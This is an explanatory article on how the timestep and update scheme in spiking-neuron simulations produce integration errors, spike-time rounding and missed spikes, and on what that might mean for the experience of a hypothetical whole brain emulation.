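# Timesteps in Brain Simulation and Whether They Could Change an Emulated Mind's Experience

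## What is a timestep, and why might it matter to an emulated mind?

A timestep is the amount of simulated time, meaning time inside the model, by which a computer simulation advances in one update. Weather forecasters, engineers and physicists all use timesteps because a digital computer cannot follow a continuous process through every instant. It computes the state of the process at one moment, then at a slightly later one, and so on. In neuroscience, the process is the electrical activity of nerve cells. The voltage across a neuron's membrane changes smoothly, and the billions of neurons in a brain send signals without a shared clock, but a simulation usually advances them all together, a fraction of a millisecond at a time.

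For most purposes, the choice of timestep is a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. It raises further questions in whole brain emulation, the so far hypothetical project of scanning a particular brain and running a software model faithful enough to behave like the original. If such a model had a mind, that mind would depend on a computation that advances in discrete steps, whereas activity in the original brain changes continuously. Whether this difference could alter what the emulated person does or feels is a question partly for numerical analysis and partly for the philosophy of mind.

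### A neuron as an equation

Signals from other neurons arrive through junctions called synapses and push a neuron's voltage up or down. When the voltage rises to a threshold, around −55 to −50 millivolts according to Naud and Gerstner, the neuron fires. The voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond, and this pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels on to other neurons. Between spikes the voltage keeps drifting, which neuroscientists call subthreshold dynamics. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of methods by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, therefore treats the neuron as a hybrid system. Some quantities evolve smoothly according to differential equations, and incoming spikes are discrete events that instantly change some of those quantities.

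The simplest model of this kind in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of an online textbook, derives it from an elementary circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and because it insulates imperfectly it also lets charge leak out, as a resistor does. Let V stand for the voltage measured from its resting value, I for the input current, R for the resistance of the membrane and C for its capacitance. The input current splits into a part that leaks away, which is V/R by Ohm's law, and a part that charges the membrane, which is C times dV/dt, the rate at which V changes. So I = V/R + C dV/dt. Multiplying by R and writing τ for the product RC gives

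τ dV/dt = −V + RI

The term −V is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward rest faster the further away it is. RI is the drive, the level at which V would settle if the current stayed constant. The membrane time constant τ determines how quickly V changes. Without input, V loses about 63 per cent of its distance from rest in a time τ, which is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron, roughly ten times the length of a spike.

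The equation itself doesn't produce spikes, so the model adds them with two rules. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike at that instant. V then drops at once to a reset value below the threshold and follows the equation again. The model leaves out the shape of the spike because, according to the textbook, a given neuron's spikes all look roughly alike, so their shape can't carry information. Suppose the drive RI is 20 millivolts, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, τ is 10 milliseconds and V starts from rest. After t milliseconds, V is 20(1 − e^(−t/10)) millivolts above rest, so it reaches the threshold after 13.86 milliseconds. If V resets to rest each time, the neuron fires about 72 times a second.

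Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a much more detailed model in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon (the long output fibre) of a squid neuron. As the historical review *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* recounts, their description was purely mathematical and accurately reproduced how a spike arises and travels. It has three currents in place of the single leak. In the notation of *CellExcite*, a paper on simulation software for excitable cells, slightly simplified, the voltage obeys

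C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

The three bracketed terms are for the sodium current, the potassium current and a residual leak. Each g is the largest conductance that current can have, and each E is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The letters m, h and n are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how readily sodium and potassium can cross the membrane. Each gate drifts towards a value that depends on V, so three more equations are solved alongside this one, and all four affect each other. The equations produce the spike and its shape, so the modeller doesn't need to add it by rule. A rising voltage lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further, until the slower gates bring it back down. A simulator still needs a criterion for when a spike has happened, so that it can pass the spike on to other neurons.

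The extra detail takes much more computation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, quotes an estimate that simulating one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1,200 arithmetical operations, compared with 5 for an integrate-and-fire neuron.

### From a curve to a list of numbers

Both models define V at every instant, and any stretch of time contains infinitely many instants. A digital computer stores finitely many numbers and performs finitely many operations, so it can hold V only at selected moments. For the neuron with the 20-millivolt drive, a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds produces a list that begins 0, 0.199, 0.396, 0.591. The list later gives 14.97 millivolts at 13.8 milliseconds and 15.02 millivolts at 13.9, so the continuous voltage crosses the threshold at a moment between these two entries.

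The list is still necessary even though the formula for the curve gives V at any moment, because the formula holds only while the input follows a known course. In a network, every arriving spike changes the input. Brette and colleagues give the example of a neuron with 10,000 synapses in a cortex where neurons fire once a second on average. Such a neuron receives a new spike about every tenth of a millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no comparable formula, so simulators advance them by approximate rules.

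The plainest of these rules is the Euler method, which Neuromatch, an online course, teaches on the integrate-and-fire neuron. It takes the rate of change at the start of the step and treats it as constant until the end. With h for the length of the step,

V(t + h) = V(t) + (h/τ)(−V(t) + RI)

In the example, the list's first entry is 0.200, while the true value is 0.199. A programmer can avoid even that small error for linear equations like this one. *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, part of the documentation for the spiking-network simulator NEST, describes a method that multiplies the neuron's state at each step by a fixed matrix, calculated beforehand from the equations. This gives the exact solution for the end of the step. Every voltage in the list can therefore be correct, even though the list has no values for the times between steps.

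Simulated time is also different from clock time, the time that passes in the room where the computer stands. At a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated second takes 10,000 steps, whether the computer finishes them in a minute or a millisecond. Each step takes 6 milliseconds of clock time in the one-minute run, sixty times the interval it represents, and a thousandth of that interval in the one-millisecond run. Both runs produce the same values at all 10,000 steps. Halving the timestep doubles the number of steps, but a computer twice as fast will finish them in the same clock time.

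The ratio of computing time to simulated time has varied enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that in the days of Hodgkin and Huxley, calculating a single action potential took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, and that in 2005, simulating one second of a model with a hundred billion neurons took fifty days. An emulation that slow could not hold a conversation with anyone outside, but if its simulated environment ran equally slowly, everything in it would seem to happen at the usual speed.

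### Emulation, experience and function

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. In everyday usage any computed model is a simulation, so an emulation is a simulation that reproduces a system's workings as well as its results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

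"Some suitable level" doesn't specify the timestep, among other things. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 1,000 steps per simulated second for a network of spiking neurons, to 10,000 for a model that includes membrane currents, to a million billion for one that tracks single molecules. They also allow an emulation to diverge from its original through noise or chaos, as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

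Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known circuit dynamics, and feasibility runs near human scale with heavily simplified biology. They do not cover consciousness. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's possible criteria of success is a "mind emulation" with subjective states of the same kind as the original's, but they decline to examine it because they consider the conceptual difficulties too great.

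Philosophers call those subjective states phenomenal experience, meaning what it is like for the subject to see a colour or have a pain. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines himself at a basketball game, with the bright red and yellow of the players' uniforms, the shouting of the crowd and a throbbing headache. The felt qualities of such states are called qualia. A camera with the right software can sort red shirts from yellow ones, but that ability alone does not settle whether there is anything it is like to be the camera.

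Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on its role in a system, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and that the system's material makes no difference in itself. *Function and Phenomenology* recommends the hypothesis that experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. Chalmers defends a weaker version, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, in which experience is something further but follows from a system's organisation by a law of nature. He argues for this by imagining neurons gradually replaced by silicon chips. Opponents reply that consciousness may need the right biochemistry, or that a silicon copy might be conscious but see blue where its original sees red.

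Chalmers uses "functional organisation" to mean an abstract pattern of causes and effects. He specifies one by giving a set of components, the possible states of each, rules for how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and rules for the outputs. The description leaves out what the components are made of. It must be fine-grained enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

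The phrase "previous states" suits a computer better than a brain. Every state after the first in a stepped simulation has an immediate predecessor, but no state in a continuous process does, because there is always another moment between any two. Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition also uses steps, obtaining the state at time t + 1 from the state at time t. One can apply either definition to a brain by taking its state at a fixed interval, such as every tenth of a millisecond, and asking how each state depends on the one before and on the input in between. But someone has to choose that interval. Chalmers's definition allows for finer or coarser divisions of a system's parts and of their states, but does not specify how to divide time.

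### Three choices, and two ways they could matter

Besides the size of the step, the builder of an emulation has to choose how to schedule updates. A fixed-step (or clock-driven) simulation updates every neuron at each tick of a regular clock, while an event-driven simulation jumps from one spike or input to the next and updates only the neurons it affects. The builder also has to choose which values each update uses. In a synchronous update, the computer works out every neuron's next state from the same earlier state, as if all the neurons changed at once. In an asynchronous update, neurons change separately, and a change in one can immediately affect the next neuron's update. Brette and colleagues use "synchronous" as another name for clock-driven and "asynchronous" for event-driven, and the pairs often go together in practice. But a programmer could keep a regular clock and still update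 the neurons one after another within each tick, using each new value immediately in the updates that follow.

Any of these choices might change what the emulated brain does. A spike might come slightly late or not at all, other neurons would respond to the difference, and the emulated person might eventually say a different word. Researchers can investigate this without a theory of consciousness by running the same model with a finer step or a different schedule and comparing the spikes. If experience depends on neural activity, a large enough change in the activity would presumably change the experience too.

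Stepping could conceivably also change the experience without changing anything the brain does. An emulation's neurons might all fire exactly when the original's would have, so that it calls the uniforms bright red and complains of the headache at the right moment. The red might still look paler to it, the headache might come in flashes, or it might have no experience at all, because the computer calculates nothing between updates. Comparing runs can't settle this, because the runs agree by hypothesis, including in everything the emulation says about how it feels. A functionalist will deny all three possibilities, provided that the stepped computation has the brain's organisation. Someone who ties experience to the chemistry of neurons, or to the physical continuity of neural processes, can't rely on that argument.

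## How does a fixed-step simulation go wrong?

A fixed-step simulation repeats the same short routine at every tick of its clock, and each of its errors comes from a particular part of that routine. In the version Brette and colleagues describe, the program first advances the state of every neuron by one timestep, h, then compares each neuron's voltage with the threshold. For every neuron that has reached the threshold, the program emits a spike, applies its effect to the downstream neurons and resets the voltage of the neuron that fired. When spikes take time to travel, the program stores each one in a circular list with one slot for each coming tick, and applies its effect when the clock reaches the slot for its arrival time.

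The neuron from the previous section has a drive of 20 millivolts, a threshold 15 millivolts above rest and a membrane time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. After a spike it resets to rest, which counts as zero. With a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage is just below the threshold at the 13.8-millisecond tick and just above it at 13.9, so the program records a spike and sets the voltage to zero. The voltage crossed the threshold between the two ticks, but under the convention in NEST's *Scheduling and simulation flow*, a spike's time is always the end of the step in which the crossing happened. If the spike takes 1 millisecond to reach the next neuron, the program writes it ten slots ahead. A voltage recording from such a simulation never shows a value above the threshold, because the program resets the voltage before recording it.

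### The error in a single step, and in many

The update may be slightly wrong before the program tests any threshold. Euler's rule follows a straight line across each step, while the true curve bends away from that line. The resulting error is about h²/2 times the rate at which the slope changes. At the start of the example the slope is 2 millivolts per millisecond, and it is falling by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond every millisecond. A step of 0.1 milliseconds therefore overshoots by about 0.001 millivolts.

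Numerical analysts call this the local error. It depends on the square of h, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. But reaching the same moment then takes twice as many steps, so the accumulated, or global, error only halves. After 10 milliseconds the true voltage is 12.642 millivolts. Euler's rule overestimates it by 0.384 millivolts with a 1-millisecond step, 0.037 with a 0.1-millisecond step and 0.0037 with a 0.01-millisecond step, so each tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as much computation.

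The total error is smaller than the first step's error multiplied by the number of steps. A hundred overshoots of 0.001 millivolts would add up to 0.1 millivolts, nearly three times the actual error. Later steps add smaller errors because the curve is flatter there, and the leak shrinks earlier errors by pulling any two voltages under the same drive towards each other.

### When the step is too long

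With Euler's rule, the leak has this steadying effect only if the step is short enough. Let D be the distance between the voltage and the level of 20 millivolts at which it would settle if the neuron had no threshold. In the true solution, D shrinks in every step by the factor e^(−h/τ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Substituting D into Euler's rule gives a different factor:

D(t + h) = (1 − h/τ) D(t)

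For a step shorter than τ, this multiplier lies between 0 and 1 too, and the voltage approaches its resting level smoothly, if a little too fast. When h equals τ, the voltage jumps to that level, 20 millivolts, in a single step. Between τ and 2τ, the multiplier is negative, so the voltage lands alternately above and below the resting level. With a step of 15 milliseconds and no threshold, it goes from 0 to 30, then 15, then 22.5. Beyond 2τ, each swing is larger than the last. A step of 25 milliseconds takes the voltage from 0 to 50, then to −25 and then to 87.5, and the numbers keep growing until the computer can't store them.

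Practical simulations use much shorter steps than 25 milliseconds. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (Gebhardt, Ororbia and colleagues, 2026) gives typical steps of 0.1 to 1 millisecond and membrane time constants of 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 0.999. Problems arise when something in the model changes faster than the membrane. For example, some models include synaptic currents that rise in a tenth of a millisecond. For such a current, Euler's rule with a 1-millisecond step has a multiplier of 1 − 10, or −9. The fastest component limits the step for the whole neuron, even if it contributes little to the voltage.

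Changing the step can also change the model by accident. Suppose a programmer represents each incoming spike as a current that lasts for exactly one step. Under Euler's rule, that current raises the voltage by (h/τ)RI. If the programmer then shortens the step tenfold to gain accuracy, each spike has a tenth of its former effect, so the simulation gets worse and the neuron may stop firing. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest setting the resistance R to τ/h as a practical way to get such neurons to fire. The step then cancels out, and a spike has the same effect at any h.

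### Better rules for the same step

Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the slope at more than one point within a step and combine the results. The simplest of them multiplies D by 1 − h/τ + h²/(2τ²), which is closer to the true factor, and its global error shrinks with the square of h. In the example, with a step of 1 millisecond, the method is off by 0.013 millivolts after 10 milliseconds, about a thirtieth of Euler's error. But it becomes unstable at the same step size as Euler's method, 2τ. Its accuracy also depends on the curve being smooth, and resets and incoming spikes put jumps or kinks in the curve. Standard Runge-Kutta methods need modification to handle these interruptions properly, as Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2008) point out in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*.

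Implicit methods deal with the instability. The simplest one uses the slope at the end of the step instead of the start. That slope depends on a voltage that hasn't been computed yet, so the program has to solve an equation for it. For the leaky neuron the equation is easy to solve, and the multiplier becomes 1/(1 + h/τ), which is between 0 and 1 for any step length. The voltage therefore can't oscillate or grow without bound, but it can still be inaccurate. With a step of 25 milliseconds, the multiplier is 0.29, while the correct value is 0.08.

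Brette and colleagues say that implicit methods are usually used for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose currents change very quickly during a spike. With an ordinary second-order Runge-Kutta method, such neurons can need very short steps. In *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, a model neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, produced an incorrect spike at a step of 0.05 milliseconds. The curve began to take the right shape at 0.03 milliseconds, and the simulations used 0.005. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10,000 steps per simulated second for a brain model with membrane currents corresponds to a step of 0.1 milliseconds, twice the length that failed here. Their estimate could still hold with an implicit method, which may tolerate a longer step, so judging whether a timestep is short enough requires knowing the method too.

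### Exact voltages at every tick

Exact integration, introduced in the previous section, avoids these approximations. For the leaky neuron under a constant drive, this means multiplying D by the true factor, e^(−h/τ), at each step.

In a network the drive isn't constant, because each incoming spike sets off a synaptic current that rises and fades. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, treat a neuron of this kind. Its state consists of three numbers: the voltage, the synaptic current, and an auxiliary quantity that makes the current rise before it fades. If y stands for the three together, they obey dy/dt = Ay, where A is a three-by-three matrix of constants, and the exact update is

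y(t + h) = e^(Ah) y(t)

e^(Ah) is shorthand for the sum 1 + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + (Ah)³/6 and so on, where 1 stands for the matrix that leaves y unchanged. The sum has infinitely many terms but converges to a matrix of nine numbers. Euler's rule amounts to keeping the first two terms, the second-order Runge-Kutta method the first three, and exact integration all of them. If several spikes arrive at the same tick, the program adds their strengths and applies the total, because the effects of separate inputs add in a linear system.

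Rotter and Diesmann introduced this technique to neuronal modelling in *Exact digital simulation of time-invariant linear systems with applications to neuronal modeling* (1999). They compared it with several general-purpose solvers on integrate-and-fire neurons and found that it consistently gave the smallest errors in both the voltage between spikes and the spike times.

The update is exact only if the equations are linear, which rules out the Hodgkin-Huxley model, where the voltage multiplies gates that depend on the voltage. Even with linear equations, the arithmetic needs care. NEST uses a separate calculation for neurons whose synaptic and membrane time constants are nearly equal, because the matrix becomes numerically unstable there. Morrison and colleagues reduced the voltage error of a non-spiking neuron from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ millivolts by rearranging the terms of the update.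 Errors that small come from the computer's limited number of digits, not the timestep.

### A regular neuron that runs late

The example neuron shows that a simulation can have correct voltages at the ticks and still get the spike times wrong. The true interval between its spikes is always 10 ln 4, or 13.863 milliseconds, because the voltage starts from zero under the same drive each time. A fixed-step simulation replaces this interval with a whole number of steps.

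| Method | Step (ms) | Interval between spikes (ms) | Error per interval (ms) | Time of the 72nd spike (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | none | 13.863 | 0 | 998.1 |
| Exact integration | 0.1 | 13.9 | +0.037 | 1,000.8 |
| Euler | 0.1 | 13.8 | −0.063 | 993.6 |
| Exact integration | 1 | 14 | +0.137 | 1,008 |
| Euler | 1 | 14 | +0.137 | 1,008 |

With exact integration and a 0.1-millisecond step, the neuron fires 0.037 milliseconds late. It also resets late, so the next interval starts late and adds the same delay again. After 72 spikes, or about a second of simulated time, the neuron is 2.7 milliseconds behind the true solution. The 72nd spike should fall just inside the first second but falls just outside it, so the simulation produces 71 spikes in that second instead of 72.

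Euler's rule at the same step makes the neuron fire early. The rule overestimates the voltage, so the neuron would cross the threshold at about 13.79 milliseconds, and rounding up to the next tick recovers only a little of the difference. At a step of 1 millisecond the two methods give the same firing time, but only by coincidence. At 13 milliseconds the true voltage is 14.55 millivolts, while Euler's rule gives 14.92. Both are below the threshold, and both methods are above it a millisecond later, so the rounding hides an error of more than a third of a millivolt. Halving the step, the usual check on a simulation's accuracy, would not reveal the error, because both methods still give 14 milliseconds at a step of 0.5 milliseconds.

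Spike-time rounding can therefore add to the integration error or mask it, and it remains even when the voltages are exact. In that case, the spike is late by at most h. Morrison and colleagues found that this error shrinks only in proportion to the step, like the global error of Euler's rule. Incoming spikes are rounded too, because a simulation on a fixed grid has to move each arrival to a tick. Transmission delays must be whole numbers of steps, and so must the refractory period, the couple of milliseconds after a spike during which the neuron can't respond.

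The direction of the error varies between simulators. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* includes tests of single neurons against a near-exact reference. NEST on its grid lagged slightly behind the reference, most visibly at a step of 1 millisecond, because it always rounds spike times up. SpiNNaker, a computer built for spiking networks, ran slightly ahead, probably because its number format is less precise and it calculates the decay of the synaptic input separately from the voltage.

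### Spikes between the ticks

A simulation can keep its fixed steps and still avoid rounding spike times by recording when within a step each spike occurred. Morrison and colleagues store each spike's step number and an offset, the time from the start of that step to the threshold crossing. The program finds the offset by interpolation. In the example, the voltage was 14.968 millivolts at 13.8 milliseconds and 15.018 at 13.9. A straight line between these two points crosses 15 millivolts at 13.8631 milliseconds, about a ten-thousandth of a millisecond from the true crossing. Rounding to the tick gave an error of 0.037 milliseconds, over 300 times as large. With a step of 1 millisecond, interpolation gives 13.869, so a simulation with steps ten times as long can time the first spike more accurately than one that rounds.

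Fitting a curve through the same points is even more accurate. Morrison and colleagues found that with a polynomial of order n, the timing error shrinks in proportion to h to the power n + 1. With a cubic polynomial, halving the step cuts the error to a sixteenth, until it reaches about 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds, the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The researchers also found that a simulation has to time both outgoing and incoming spikes precisely. Using exact arrival times barely improved spike timing when outgoing spikes were still rounded to the nearest tick. Interpolating outgoing spikes but moving incoming ones to the grid left a voltage error that shrank only in proportion to h.

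A simulation can do all this and keep its regular clock because of the transmission delay. If every spike takes at least one step to reach its target, two neurons can't influence each other within a step. The program therefore has every spike that will arrive during a step before the step begins, and it can take the neurons through the step one at a time. One version sorts a neuron's incoming spikes by arrival time and uses the exact matrix to advance from each to the next. A faster version again relies on linearity. When it receives a spike, it calculates what the spike's effect will be at the end of the step, and it adds up these effects in any order.

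The extra work makes a simulation slower at most step sizes. But researchers usually need a certain accuracy, whatever the step size, so Morrison and colleagues compared run times at equal error. They measured the error in a single neuron receiving about 16,000 random spikes a second, and the run time in a network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses whose neurons received input at the same rate. The ordinary grid was faster if an error of more than 0.023 milliseconds in spike timing was acceptable. For greater accuracy, allowing spikes between the ticks was faster, because the simulation could use longer steps. In *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times*, Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues (2010) showed that spike times found in this way are indistinguishable from those of an event-driven simulation, and take less computation. According to NEST's *Questions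 and answers about precise neurons*, their method works for any neuron model with a threshold condition, whatever equations govern the voltage between spikes.

### Spikes that leave no trace

Interpolation helps only if the program detects that there was a spike. Suppose a neuron's voltage is 14.9 millivolts at one tick. In the middle of the step, an incoming spike lifts it to 15.1, above the threshold, so the neuron should fire. By the next tick the voltage has fallen back to 14.95. The values at both ticks are correct, but both are below the threshold, so the program records no spike. This error is much larger than a rounding error, because the neurons downstream lose an input and the neuron itself stays just under the threshold instead of resetting, so it may fire at the next small input.

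Such an excursion is more likely when steps are longer, and when inputs are strong and rare rather than weak and frequent. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* (Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2018) measured how often it happens in a simulation that tests the threshold at every incoming spike as well as at every tick. At biologically realistic synaptic strengths, where one spike moves the voltage by less than a millivolt, the program missed fewer than one spike in a million tests, and at the weakest strengths fewer than one in a hundred million. At strengths above a millivolt, it missed up to one in 500.

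These rates are per test, and a busy neuron is tested many times. Krishnan and colleagues simulated one neuron that received 250,000 weak inputs a second and fired only seven times a second. Even at one miss in a hundred million tests, it would lose a spike every 400 seconds, or about one in 2,800. For a network of some 10,000 neurons, each firing around 10 times a second, NEST gives a figure of up to five missed spikes a second. That is at most about one spike in 20,000, which is negligible for an average firing rate but might matter in a circuit that depends on one particular spike.

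In models with linear dynamics, a program can avoid losing spikes entirely. Krishnan and colleagues follow the threshold backward in time through one step to find every combination of voltage and synaptic current from which the neuron will fire before the step ends. The program then needs only a few inequalities to check whether the neuron's present state is among them. The check made simulations 20 to 30 per cent slower in most of the conditions they tried. The check is hardly necessary for more realistic neurons. Once a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron starts to fire, its sodium current drives the voltage far past any threshold, so the voltage can't cross it and return unnoticed between two ticks.

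### One neuron, one input, several steps

The example neuron's errors add up because its input is constant. No change in the input affects when the neuron fires, so a delay in one spike passes in full to the next. In a brain, the input varies from moment to moment, and its timing largely determines when neurons spike.

Brette and colleagues tested this more natural case on a leaky neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Every run received the same random series of input spikes, at 250 a second. Each spike raised the voltage by a tenth of the distance from rest to threshold. They ran the neuron with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 milliseconds and compared the results with an event-driven run, which placed every input at its exact time. The formula for the voltage between inputs was exact, so the differences came from moving the inputs to ticks.

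The runs soon began to differ. Most of the differences were slight and died away at a rate set by the membrane time constant. Under strong input, they could build up until some spikes came noticeably late, others disappeared, and new ones appeared. Over long periods, however, the neuron's firing statistics stayed the same.

Even so small a shift can delete a spike. Delaying one input by 0.1 milliseconds gives it slightly less time to leak away, so what remains of it later is half a per cent too large, or at most 0.0005 of the distance from rest to threshold. Usually that makes no difference, but if the voltage peaks within that margin of the threshold, the shift determines whether the neuron fires. The voltage then resets to zero in one run and stays near the threshold in the other, so the gap between the runs instantly grows about two thousandfold. The leak then shrinks the gap to less than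 1 per cent of that size within 100 milliseconds, unless the mismatch has caused another mismatch in the meantime.

*EvtSNN* reports the same recovery in a comparison of its event-driven simulator with Brian2, a clock-driven one. Brian2's voltages stayed close to the event-driven ones with a step of 0.01 milliseconds, but the firing pattern changed with a step of 1 millisecond. Even where the spikes failed to match, the voltages tended to converge again after a while, probably because the effect of the neuron's earlier state had leaked away. This recovery depends on the neuron receiving the same input in both simulations, as it did in these tests. In a network, a neuron that fires a spike late or misses it changes the input to every neuron it connects to.

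## Do event-driven simulations avoid the error, and what do they leave out?

An event-driven simulation has no regular ticks. The program calculates when the next spike will happen, goes directly to that moment and works out the consequences. For neuron models simple enough to allow this, the method avoids integration error, spike-time rounding and the loss of spikes between ticks, apart from tiny errors in the computer's arithmetic. But few models are simple enough, and the program calculates almost nothing about what happens between events.

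### A list of spikes that may never happen

The program keeps a sorted list of when each neuron will next fire if it receives no further input. In the algorithm that Brette and colleagues describe, each round begins with the neuron due to fire first. The program advances that neuron to the moment it fires, resets it and applies the spike to its target neurons. It then recalculates the next firing times of the neuron and its targets, and updates the list.

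Most entries are provisional, because an incoming spike can bring a scheduled spike forward, delay it or cancel it. The earliest entry is certain, because no other neuron in the list fires soon enough to change it. The program also places any input from outside the network in order of time, so it can't arrive unexpectedly.

Suppose that neurons A, B and C have the 10-millisecond membrane time constant and 15-millivolt threshold of the earlier example, and that spikes reach their targets instantly. A and C have a constant drive of 20 millivolts and start at 14 and 10 millivolts. A will therefore fire after 10 ln(6/5), or 1.823 milliseconds, and C after 10 ln 2, or 6.931 milliseconds. B has no constant drive. It starts at 10 millivolts with a synaptic current left over from an earlier input, equivalent to a drive of 40 millivolts that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Writing x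 for e^(−t/10), B's voltage is

V = 50x − 40x²

This first reaches 15 millivolts when x is 0.75, which is after 2.877 milliseconds.

Each spike from A inhibits B, lowering its voltage by 3 millivolts. The program processes A's spike first, when B has reached 13.89 millivolts, and the inhibition takes B down to 10.89. The fading current can now lift B to only 13.46 millivolts, so the program removes B's scheduled spike from the list. It then resets A to zero and schedules A's next spike for 13.863 milliseconds later.

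| Neuron | Next spike as listed at the start (ms) | Next spike as listed after A fires (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.823 | 15.686 |
| B | 2.877 | none |
| C | 6.931 | 6.931 |

Each spike from B raises C's voltage by 1.5 millivolts. If the program had accepted B's entry at the start along with A's, the false spike would have made C fire at 4.700 milliseconds instead of 6.931.

Transmission delays make more of the scheduled spikes certain. If A's spike took 2 milliseconds to reach B, it would arrive at 3.823 milliseconds, after B had fired. A new spike can't affect any neuron until at least the shortest delay in the network has passed, so once the program has accounted for spikes already in transit, every spike scheduled within that time will happen. Cessac, Rochel and Viéville (2008), in *Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation*, use this to process the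 events within a short enough window in any order, while keeping each event's time at full precision.

### Which neurons can a program predict?

For each neuron, the algorithm must calculate the state at any later time, without working through the times in between, and the time of the next spike, if there is one. The leaky neuron allows both calculations. With a constant drive, a logarithm gives the spike time. B's fading current led to a quadratic equation only because one time constant is exactly twice the other. In most cases the program has to find the spike time by a numerical search along a known curve, and it can make the result as precise as the computer's numbers allow.

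In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the voltage and the gates depend on each other, and no formula gives the voltage over time. A program has to approximate later states step by step, so it can't detect a spike until its steps reach it.

A few models between these two do qualify. Tonnelier, Belmabrouk and Martinez, in *Event-driven simulations of nonlinear integrate-and-fire neurons*, treat the quadratic neuron, in which the rate of change depends on the square of the voltage. Beyond a certain point, the voltage rises faster and faster by itself, which resembles the start of a real spike better than a fixed threshold does. Even with fading synaptic currents, the voltage has an exact solution in terms of standard functions called Bessel functions. The program searches for a spike time only if the neuron's state lies above a curve that separates states leading to a spike from states that sink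 back to rest.

Event-driven simulation can take a lot of computation. Tonnelier and colleagues simulated 100 quadratic neurons under heavy random input. With inhibition blocked, the neurons fired about 380 times a second, and every input meant recalculating every neuron's next spike. One simulated second took about 20 minutes on a laptop. To speed up larger networks, they tried searching for the next spike among only 59 randomly chosen neurons. The earliest spike in that sample has a 95 per cent chance of being among the first 5 per cent in the whole network. A network of 1,000 neurons still synchronised as before, but the algorithm is no longer exact with this shortcut, because the spike it accepts may not be the earliest.

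### Exact about the model

Tonnelier and colleagues call a simulation "exact" if a computer can calculate the spike times from a formula for the voltage, as precisely as the computer allows. In their own runs, spike times were precise to about 10⁻⁷ milliseconds. Viéville and Cessac (2007), in *Are biological neurons that vicious?*, point out that rounding errors remain even in exact simulations and could matter in a network that is very sensitive to its starting state.

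Viéville and Cessac also argue that real spikes don't have such precise times. A spike has a rounded peak, and electrical noise in the membrane makes its timing uncertain. They estimate the uncertainty as the square root of the noise divided by the curvature of the peak, and arrive at 0.1 milliseconds. However, the values they quote, 10 microvolts of noise and a curvature of 100 millivolts per millisecond squared, give 0.01 milliseconds. Either figure is at least a hundred thousand times coarser than the precision of the calculation. Many of these models also reset the voltage instantly after a spike, which is a simplification because a real neuron's voltage takes time to fall.

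An exact simulation can therefore still be a poor model of a brain. A builder who chose leaky neurons to get exact spike times would leave out the sodium and potassium gates, and so the way a real neuron starts a spike. A Hodgkin-Huxley model with small numerical errors might reproduce the original brain's spikes more closely than an exactly solved leaky model.

### What the two methods cost

Brette and colleagues compare the computing cost of the two methods per simulated second. Let N be the number of neurons, F the number of spikes each fires per second, p the number of synapses per neuron and h the timestep in seconds. A fixed-step simulation costs about

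c_U N/h + c_P F N p

The first term is for updating every neuron at every tick, with c_U the cost of one update. The second is for delivering the spikes, with c_P the cost of one delivery. An event-driven simulation costs about

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) F N p

For each spike delivered, the simulator must now update the target neuron, calculate its next spike time (c_S) and keep the list in order (c_Q). The amount of work no longer depends on a timestep, so greater precision takes almost no extra computation.

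Brette and colleagues' figures for the cortex are one spike a second and 10,000 synapses per neuron. At that rate, an event-driven simulation updates each neuron 10,000 times a second. A fixed-step simulation with a 0.1-millisecond step does the same number of updates but takes less computation, because it delivers each spike by simple addition. With a 0.001-millisecond step, it needs a million updates per neuron each second, and the event-driven method will probably take less computation. If the neurons fire ten times a second, the event-driven method needs 100,000 updates per neuron each second, while the fixed-step method at 0.1 milliseconds still needs 10,000.

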